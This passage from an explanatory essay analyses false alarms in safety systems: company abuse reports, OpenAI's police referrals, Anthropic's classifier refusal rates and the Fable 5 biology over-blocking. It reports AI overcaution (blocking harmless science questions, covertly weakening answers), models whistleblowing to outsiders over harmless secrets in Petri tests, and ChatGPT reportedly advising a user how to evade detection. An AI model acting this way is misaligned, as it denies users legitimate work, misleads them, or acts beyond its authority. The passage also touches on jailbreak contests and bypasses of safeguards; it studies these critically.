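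By then the reports had also misled the public. On the reporting form, Amazon had ticked the "Generative AI" box, which companies used for several different things. In the first half of 2025, the centre received 485,000 reports with that label, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, and most turned out not to concern abuse material at all.

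The threat of a fine can't fully explain Amazon's conduct. Google and OpenAI scanned their training data under the same law, and the centre told Bloomberg that Amazon's peers had together sent only "a handful" of such reports, which contained more detail. Amazon changed its approach after the press and the Senate began asking about the false alarms. By August 2026, people were checking Amazon's matches from the public web before the company reported them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

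### Meta's tips and the REPORT Act

A new law can lead to more reports by widening what companies must report. The REPORT Act of 2024 required technology companies for the first time to report the online enticement of children, according to Ossoff (2026), a senator who worked on it. Enticement is harder to detect than a copy of a known image because the software has to infer from a conversation what one person wants and whether the other is a child.

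In February 2026, US investigators testified about "junk" tips from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The centre made similar complaints in a letter to Grassley the next month. Meta had sent it nearly 11 million reports in 2025, and the centre found quality problems in almost 1.2 million that concerned enticement or child sex trafficking. Some reports were duplicates, and some showed violence unrelated to child exploitation. Others came from a tool meant to detect children posing as adults, but had flagged actual adults.

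The centre also found 11 cases in which Meta had failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts, so sending millions of reports evidently doesn't guarantee that the most urgent cases are escalated.

In its reply to Grassley on 19 May, Meta (2026) attributed the surge in enticement reports partly to the REPORT Act, and blamed a wave of duplicates in mid-2025 on new scanning on Instagram, which it had since fixed. In September 2025, Meta and the centre introduced a category for less serious sexual conversations, which the centre was supposed to keep as information instead of sending straight to investigators. In January 2026, Meta discovered that the centre was sending them to investigators anyway because of a coding error. Excluding reports about abuse images, fixing the error cut the number of Meta's reports reaching investigators by about 45%.

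If Meta is right about the coding error, some of the tips that investigators called junk were ones it had already marked as low priority. A tip they called junk could still have been true. Investigators told Meta that some of its reports about suspected children didn't explain why it thought the user was a child, so they couldn't persuade a judge to approve a search. Meta has since added more of the conversation and the user's profile text to its reports.

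Meta's answer about suicidal children shows how hard it is for a company to report less. Meta said the centre had asked it to concentrate on the most urgent cases. A company that raises its threshold at a responder's request will miss more of the less obvious cases, and the same responder may later list those misses in a letter to a senator. It isn't clear from Meta's reply whether that happened with these 11.

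In August 2026, the centre told Grassley that all eight companies in his inquiry had significantly improved their reporting. Grassley credits the inquiry, but in Meta's case several of the changes came before it, including the new category and the first fix for the violent content.

### The referral that OpenAI didn't make

Companies also sometimes report too little. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, about a dozen employees looked at the messages, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it and banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

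The detector had worked in June, and the miss came afterwards, when people decided whether to escalate. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government in a letter of 26 February that reviewers hadn't found the "credible and imminent planning" that a police referral then required. OpenAI has also cited users' privacy and the distress that a needless police visit can cause.

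OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria some months before the letter. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time, and mental-health experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new rules, and promised further changes in response to the killings. Those included direct contacts with the Canadian police and regular reviews of its automated systems' thresholds.

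No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police already knew the attacker, had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. A warning from OpenAI might have led them to act, or only to make one more visit that failed to prevent an attack eight months later. The attacker also opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after police released the attacker's name. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* relays a magazine's report that ChatGPT advised the user of that account to avoid detection by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. Because nobody had flagged the second account, a lower threshold for referring flagged accounts would not have helped with it.

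After the attack, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives and threatened legislation, and the province and survivors are suing the company for negligence. Someone who gets a needless visit from the police may never learn that OpenAI prompted it, and is unlikely to cause the company nearly as much trouble. These pressures encourage more referrals, regardless of how many are warranted.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or at least 15 a week. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't publish a figure for any earlier quarter, or say how many referrals led to an arrest or turned out to be mistaken. OpenAI makes far more reports of child exploitation, which the law requires. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of them for the first half of the year, or about 4,900 a week.

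OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news stories as support. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation. The referral may have saved the child's life or jailed an innocent man.

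### What a lower threshold would mean for 1.2 billion users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Nobody knows how many of them are planning to kill someone. Suppose 100 are in any given week, and a detector with 80% recall catches 80 of them. The table shows the results at different false-alarm rates per user per week.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent users flagged each week | Precision |
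|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12,000,000 | 0.0007% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 0.07% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 million | 12 | 87% |

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would be excellent for most detectors, but here it would mean flagging about 1,500 innocent people for every real plotter. OpenAI now makes about one referral a week for every 80 million users. Even if every referral were a mistake, the false-alarm rate of the whole process would be only about 1 in 80 million.

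The process can be that selective because people check the automated alarms. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff reviewing flagged conversations in context and passing the more serious ones to a deeper investigation. If each first review took five minutes, 120,000 alarms would need 10,000 hours a week, or about 250 full-time reviewers, which a large company can afford. But the reviewers would have to be extremely accurate, because wrongly referring just 1% of the innocent users would send police 1,200 false referrals a week.

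The best argument for referring more people is that police may have information that OpenAI lacks. People planning attacks are presumably far more common among those whose homes officers have already visited over concerns about violence than among all ChatGPT users. Suppose one in 100,000 of the people visited is planning an attack. With 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, an alarm multiplies the odds by 8,000, so the chance that it is real is about 7%. That is a hundred times higher than for users in general, and high enough to justify some inquiries. Police could check names against their records without visiting anyone, but OpenAI would have to send them the names of many innocent people, who might reasonably object.

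Van Dort argues that these decisions shouldn't be left to companies. US law lets a provider disclose messages in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to tell the authorities when they suspect a serious threat to life. Van Dort proposes that companies send threats flagged by their algorithms to a tipline modelled on the CyberTipline, where independent experts would decide which ones the police should see.

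Sending alarms to outside experts would relieve companies of a decision they may be badly placed to make. It would also recreate the incentives that Takáts described, especially if companies faced fines like the CyberTipline's. A company that can send every alarm to the experts has little reason to check them first. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, ChatGPT alone would send them more than 6 million false alarms a year, about 30% of the number of reports the CyberTipline received in 2024. The CyberTipline's experience with Amazon and Meta suggests that the experts would struggle to find the real threats.

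Other critics object to the monitoring itself. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that making AI companies liable for failing to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage the companies to watch users more closely. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Geist compares this with asking Google to monitor people's emails and report on them, which few would accept. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues instead for voluntary standards that companies would develop with the government, police and health professionals.

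Van Dort accepts that a police visit can frighten an innocent person and escalate into serious harm. People in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think doing so could bring the police to their home. OpenAI would then lose both the chance to direct them to help and the warning signs it hoped to detect.

Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on numbers that OpenAI could publish: how many conversations its software flags, how many its reviewers refer to police, and what police find when they follow up. OpenAI has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027, but has not said whether it will include any of these figures.

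## AI safety filters and agents that escalate too readily

AI companies rarely refer anyone to the police. Far more often, an alarm only stops a language model from answering. A false alarm then leaves the user without an answer, which is a much smaller harm than a police visit but can affect many more people.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is a classifier, a program that reads the exchange between a user and a language model and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses the request or passes it to a weaker model, whose answer would be less useful to someone planning an attack.

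Anthropic has published refusal rates for several generations of its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. They guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what users may ask for. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and the classifiers learn from them.

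The 2025 system had two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for Claude's answer. The second gave the answer a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. A single score above the threshold cut the answer off, so a long harmless answer had many chances to set off a false alarm.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an early prototype filter by offering people up to $15,000 to break it. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the contest measured only misses, like a test set with no harmless cases, so a filter that blocks everything would have done even better.

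### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, almost all of which was presumably harmless. Sharma and colleagues put robustness first when they set the thresholds, and they acknowledged that the refusal rate was impractically high. Even if the prototype caught every harmful request, an alarm would have multiplied the odds that a request was harmful by only about 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.44).

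For the next version they added many more harmless categories to the constitution, varied the training examples more and chose the thresholds differently. They looked for the highest recall on a set of attacks among thresholds that kept false alarms below fixed limits, which rules out a filter that blocks everything, despite its perfect recall. On one collection of real conversations, for example, the filter could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate.

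With the new method, a filter for the full range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. A second filter, for chemical weapons alone, raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the share of attack attempts that Claude refused from 14% to more than 95%. Dividing 95% by 0.38% suggests that an alarm from this filter multiplied the odds that a request was harmful by about 250, although this credits the filter with some attacks Claude would have refused anyway.

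The increase of 0.38 percentage points comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't statistically significant. It was also an average over all topics, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

Reducing refusals may have made the newer technique less robust. When Anthropic tested it publicly in February 2025, one participant found a method that worked on all eight forbidden questions. This result isn't directly comparable with the prototype's, because participants in the public trial got faster feedback on their attempts.

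Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the next generation of the filter. They ran it in the background on a month of real traffic from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. This probably overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% was a share of conversations, and a conversation can contain many queries, each with its own chance of a false alarm. The older filter also covered only chemical weapons.

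Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems more fairly by measuring each one's refusal rate as a share of production queries. They also asked people to attack each system and counted the serious vulnerabilities those people found.

| System | Queries refused | Serious ways through, per million attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 0.073% | 19 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the exchange | 0.038% | 9 | 150 |
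| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 9 | 28 |
| Final version | 0.050% | 5 | 3.5 |

On these figures, the refusal rate fell by about a third, but the final version refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Its larger gains are in cost and perhaps in robustness. The robustness figure is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous design, so luck could explain part of the difference.

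Real attempts to get help with a weapon are presumably so rare that most of the filter's alarms are still false. If one query in 100,000 is a real attempt, a filter that refuses 0.05% of queries refuses 50 in every 100,000, and at least 49 of those refusals are false alarms.

### Screening in two stages

The final version is so cheap because it reads most exchanges only briefly. A fast first stage screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier. The average cost per exchange is:

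cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

In the earlier two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the whole system uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, most of it in the first stage.

The researchers then replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already produces while it writes an answer. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, so the total falls to about 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, matching the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

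Out of a million exchanges, the probe passes about 55,000 to a second classifier, and the system refuses about 500. More than 99% of the probe's alarms therefore lead to no refusal. That many alarms could wear down human responders, but the second classifier can process them all and applies the same test to each. Anthropic likens this referral to escalating a request to a manager instead of turning the customer away.

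The probe in the first stage can have a low threshold because its false alarms only use some extra computing time. Its misses matter more, since the second classifier never checks an exchange that the probe doesn't flag. If the probe flagged every exchange, the second stage would still filter properly, but the company would no longer save computing time.

The system also has two ways to reduce false alarms from the probe itself. It averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't flag a whole answer. For exchanges that reach the second stage, it combines the probe's score with the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, and together they did better than either alone.

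Anthropic later used a similar two-stage filter for cybersecurity in its Claude Opus 5 model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the filter also checks files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a harmless question about a document could set it off if the document's contents look suspicious.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model that it considered too good at hacking to offer without strong safeguards. The model's filters screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the development of advanced AI. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request about cybersecurity or biology went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

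The 5% figure is a share of sessions and the 0.05% figure is a share of queries, so the hundredfold gap between them overstates the difference in how often the filters triggered. If a session has 20 queries, a 0.26% chance of an alarm on each is enough to affect 5% of sessions. On that assumption, Fable 5's filters triggered at most about five times as often per query as the earlier one, and they covered more subjects.

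Anthropic had set the filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection when a user finds a way around the filter. A user who gets slightly past the boundary can make only requests that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution, and has to get much further to make dangerous ones.

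A safety margin makes it harder to define a false alarm. For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four groups. It aims to block all help with crimes such as ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. It blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. It doesn't mean to block ordinary tasks such as debugging, and counts any such block as a false positive. Blocking a low-risk request is therefore what the company intended, even though it is a false alarm to a user with an honest purpose.

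Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In July, users posted screenshots of the filter flagging questions about mitochondria, cancer research and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, NDTV Profit reported in *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026).

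### Measuring the false alarms

Screenshots can show that a filter makes silly mistakes, but not how often. One user tried to measure the rate with 120 multiple-choice exam questions from the public MMLU collection. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that the filter blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

The test used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects.

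| Subject | Blocked out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

The filter blocked questions only in biology, chemistry and medicine, where it stopped 43 of 60, or 72%. The overall rate was 36% mostly because the tester took half of the questions from these subjects. If only one in twenty of a person's questions came from these subjects, the same filter would block about 3.6% of all that person's questions. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions and the tester's 36% of questions could therefore both be right.

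The blocked questions were harmless. One asked about natural selection in giraffes, and another asked how long muscles take to restore a certain chemical after intense exercise. The filter blocked more questions in high-school biology than in virology, which the tester took as a sign that it couldn't tell coursework from research. With only 15 questions in each subject, that difference could be due to chance. The test also covered only one configuration of the filter, which Anthropic could change at any time.

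The test had no harmful questions, so a filter that never raised an alarm would have scored perfectly. The clean record of Opus 4.8 therefore doesn't show that its safeguards were any good. A test with only harmful questions has the opposite weakness, because a filter that always raised an alarm would score perfectly on it.

Professional evaluators also found very different fallback and refusal rates with different mixes of questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in one general index and refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long projects. Another evaluator, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

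Vals AI's results also show how much the response to an alarm matters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model ranked 94th. Passing flagged questions to a slightly weaker model removed most of the harm on this test.

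Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 didn't get that protection by default. Their flagged requests were refused outright unless they had switched the fallback on. In the user's test, each block appeared as an error, which can halt a larger job involving several AI agents. If a job makes 50 requests and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of such jobs will have at least one.

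### The company's reasons and the critics'

Anthropic mainly argues that missing a harmful request could be catastrophic. The company says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Harmless and harmful requests can also look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom. An attacker can present dangerous work as ordinary research of this kind.

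Anthropic's second argument is that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

Critics replied that the blocked subjects are among those where a strong model could do the most good. Derya Unutmaz, a medical doctor, asked on X how the company could claim to support science when its model wouldn't list the top unanswered questions in cancer research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

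The angriest complaints were about alarms that users couldn't see. When the filter detected work on developing advanced AI, the system was to weaken the answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust any answer or benchmark result. Hiding the intervention also prevents outsiders from measuring the false-alarm rate, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the filter caused it. Anthropic apologised within about a day and made these interventions visible.

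Then a missed detection caused Anthropic far more trouble than any of the false alarms had. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it, having learned of a report that researchers had got around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone until 1 July. The company said that weaker models could also do everything the report exposed. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

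On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology filter. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

That figure covers every biology request sent to a weaker model, not just the harmless ones. If the new filter still catches everything it is meant to catch, the whole reduction came from requests that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer. By that later standard, at least 85% of the old filter's biology alarms were false, and its precision was at most 15%. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the new filter misses more of the requests it should catch.

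The update didn't resolve every complaint. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The company plans to serve those researchers by verifying their identities. This could work better than changing the threshold again, because a question about a virus is much less likely to be dangerous if it comes from a verified vaccine laboratory. Anthropic adjusted the safety interventions again when Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

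### Agents that report harmless "wrongdoing"

Sometimes there is no separate filter, and the language model itself has to judge whether to escalate. For example, it may be advising a patient on whether to go to hospital, or it may find something that looks like a crime while working through a company's files.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool for testing such behaviour. One AI model, the auditor, plays out a scenario and simulates its files, emails and software. The model being tested responds as it would to a real task. A third model then reads the transcript and scores it.

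In the whistleblowing test, the model worked as an agent inside a fictional organisation. It had a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and a general goal, such as putting patients' wellbeing first. The researchers hid evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files to see whether the model would report it. They counted only the clearest attempts, those that the judge scored 9 or 10 out of 10.

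They then varied the scenario. Models were much more likely to blow the whistle when they acted independently than when they assisted a user. When assisting, they usually just told the user. Models were also less likely to blow the whistle if the organisation's leaders seemed uninvolved, and tended to raise the matter internally instead. Dramatic hints in the documents, such as a remark that the regulator must not find out, measurably affected only two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.

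Some scenarios contained no wrongdoing and served as controls. In one, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean. The documents included a statement that this was safe, but also messages about keeping it "under wraps". Another scenario involved putting sugar in candy. Models still sometimes tried to report the organisation, though less often than when the wrongdoing was real.

Real wrongdoing made these models more likely to report, so they weren't following an always-alarm policy. But the style of the story also contributed to their reports. Anthropic suggests that they may have been playing a role in what looked like fiction, where a secret memo usually means that somebody is guilty. Real companies also keep harmless matters quiet, for example to avoid bad publicity.

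Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It compared scenarios but did not estimate how often a model would do this in real use. Every scenario was artificial, and in those set inside AI laboratories, some models' outputs mentioned that the scenario might be a test. The models also predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may behave differently.

Harmless secrets are probably much more common than real wrongdoing, so even a modest tendency to report them could make most of an agent's reports false. An email to a regulator is hard to take back and may disclose private information. Anthropic concludes that whistleblowing isn't generally appropriate for current AI systems, which often have incomplete information and misunderstand what they do have. Telling the user, as the models did in assistant roles, gives them a chance to correct a mistake before it reaches anyone else.

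### When to act and when to hand over

Agents also have to decide when to check their work with a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes an agent that estimates the chance that it is right and hands over when that estimate is below a threshold.

The best threshold depends on the costs. Handing over always costs some of a person's time. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right, but a mistake costs more than a handover would have. If *p* is the chance of being right, the agent should hand over when:

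cost of handover < (1 − *p*) × cost of a mistake

Rearranging gives the best threshold:

threshold = 1 − cost of handover ÷ cost of a mistake

If a mistake is four times as bad as a handover, an agent should hand over a decision when its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Take 100 decisions, and count each handover as 1 and each mistake as 4. An agent that is right 80% of the time makes 20 mistakes, which total 80, while handing over every decision would total 100. At 70% accuracy, the mistakes total 120, so handing over is better.

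An agent can misjudge its own accuracy or set the wrong threshold for acting. If the correct threshold is 75% and the agent overestimates its accuracy by ten points, it will act on decisions where its real chance of being right is only 65%. If its threshold is too high, it will hand over work it could have done, and at the extreme it will hand over everything and save nobody any work.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on real human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the decision. To separate a model's threshold for escalating from its confidence in its prediction, the researchers usually told it how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. They then estimated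 the accuracy at which each model would escalate half its decisions.

The last column of the table, calculated with the formula, shows how bad a mistake would have to be, relative to a handover, for that threshold to be best.

| Model | Threshold | Mistake ÷ handover cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
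| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

For the last two models, the fitted line implies that they would hand over more than half of their decisions even if they were always right, which no costs could justify. The other models' thresholds aren't right or wrong in themselves, because this part of the experiment gave the models no costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could end up with far more handovers to its staff without having decided to be more cautious. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

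The researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it handed over decisions when it had no accuracy statement. About two-thirds of the estimates were too high. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate but still handed over most of its decisions. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

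Models benefited most from being told how bad mistakes were when they could also reason at length. When a mistake was treated as four times as bad as a handover, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time. Adding this information raised the figure to 64%, extended reasoning alone left it at 62%, and both together raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with both.

Training worked even better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the stated accuracy to calculate the expected cost of acting, then compared it with the cost of a handover. The model then made almost no errors, even on the film choices, which it had not been trained on.

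The trained model still needed someone to supply the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. Its choices were still right about 84% of the time across a range of penalties, because a very large penalty for a mistake justifies a handover at almost any plausible accuracy. When the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for a handover, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right.

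## When alarming on everything is the right policy

Always raising the alarm is the least harmful policy when misses do enough harm, false alarms do little enough, and real cases are common enough. If each miss and each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, simple arithmetic gives the exact conditions.

### What each policy costs

Call the cost of a miss *M* and the cost of a false alarm *F*, and count caught cases and correct silences as free. With *p* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the average cost per case is:

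- never alarming: *p* × *M*
- always alarming: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- using a detector: *p* × (1 − *r*) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

Always alarming is therefore cheaper than never alarming when:

*M* ÷ *F* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

It is cheaper than the detector when:

*M* ÷ *F* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *r*)]

The service from earlier has 10 real cases and 9,990 harmless ones a day, so always alarming is better than never alarming only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Detector B, with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, raises no alarm on two real cases and about 9,890 harmless ones. Alarming on everything would catch those two cases but add about 9,890 false alarms, so it is better than using Detector B only if a miss is more than about 4,945 times as bad as a false alarm.

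The table shows the service's daily costs if each false alarm costs $1.

| Cost of a miss | Never alarming | Detector B | Always alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 | $120 | $9,990 |
| $100 | $1,000 | $300 | $9,990 |
| $2,000 | $20,000 | $4,100 | $9,990 |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $20,100 | $9,990 |

When a miss costs $2,000, always alarming costs half as much as doing nothing but more than twice as much as Detector B. So if a reasonable detector is available, being cheaper than doing nothing is a weak defence of always alarming.

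Both conditions are much easier to meet when real cases are common. At a base rate of 10%, always alarming beats silence if a miss is more than 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and it beats Detector B if a miss is more than about 45 times as bad. Detector B's recall also matters a lot. At the original base rate, raising its recall to 98% would increase the required ratio from 4,945 to about 49,000. Its false-alarm rate hardly matters, since raising it from 1% to 10% would lower the ratio only from 4,945 to about 4,500.

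Elkan (2001) points out a special case in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a false alarm does no more harm than correctly staying silent, the best policy is to treat every case as real, whatever the base rate, so a detector would bring no benefit.

### The threshold for a single case

A detector that estimates the probability that each case is real lets its users decide case by case. If that probability is *P*, raising the alarm costs (1 − *P*) × *F* on average and staying silent costs *P* × *M*. The alarm is the cheaper choice when:

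*P* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for raising the alarm is 50%. If a miss is 7 times as bad, as in one medical triage benchmark, the threshold is 12.5%, and if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%.

By this rule, alarming on everything is right only if even the least suspicious case has a chance of being real that is above the threshold. Suppose a miss costs $10,000 and a false alarm $1, so the threshold is about 0.01%. The cases on which Detector B raises no alarm have an average chance of about 0.02% of being real, which is why always alarming costs less than using Detector B in the last row of the table. But if half of those cases have only a 0.001% chance of being real, alarming only on the other half costs about $5,500 a day, compared with $9,990 for alarming on everything. Lowering a detector's threshold is therefore usually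 worth trying before switching to alarming on everything.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, and many programs don't produce them. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of detector whose estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1 even though they rank cases well. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a practical alternative: try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

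The harm attributed to a miss should include only what a response would have prevented. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg imagine a drug that lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but has a 1% chance of a side effect that is just as bad. Only patients with at least a 10% risk should take it. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Similarly, an alarm about even a terrible disaster is worth little if nobody can prevent it or prepare for it.

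### Decision curves

People often disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Vickers and Elkin dealt with this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) by comparing tests across a range of thresholds instead of choosing one. Each threshold stands for a different view of the costs. For each one, they calculate a test's net benefit:

net benefit = recall × *p* − false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*) × *w*

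Here *w* is the threshold as odds, *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), which equals *F* ÷ *M*. Net benefit is the gain over never alarming, measured in caught cases. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for every available test, and for treating everybody and treating nobody.

Vickers and colleagues use the example of men with a raised blood level of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. In their hypothetical group, 10% have a high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. A second test has 40% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%. That doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so *w* is 1/9.

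second test: 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.03

biopsy for everyone: 1 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9 × 1/9 = 0

For this doctor, using the test is worth as much as finding three high-grade cancers per 100 men without any unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone is worth no more than biopsying no one. These results differ at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Miss ÷ unnecessary biopsy | Net benefit of the test, per 100 men | Net benefit of biopsy for everyone, per 100 men |
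|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 3.8 | 8.2 |
| 5% | 19 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.8 | −12.5 |

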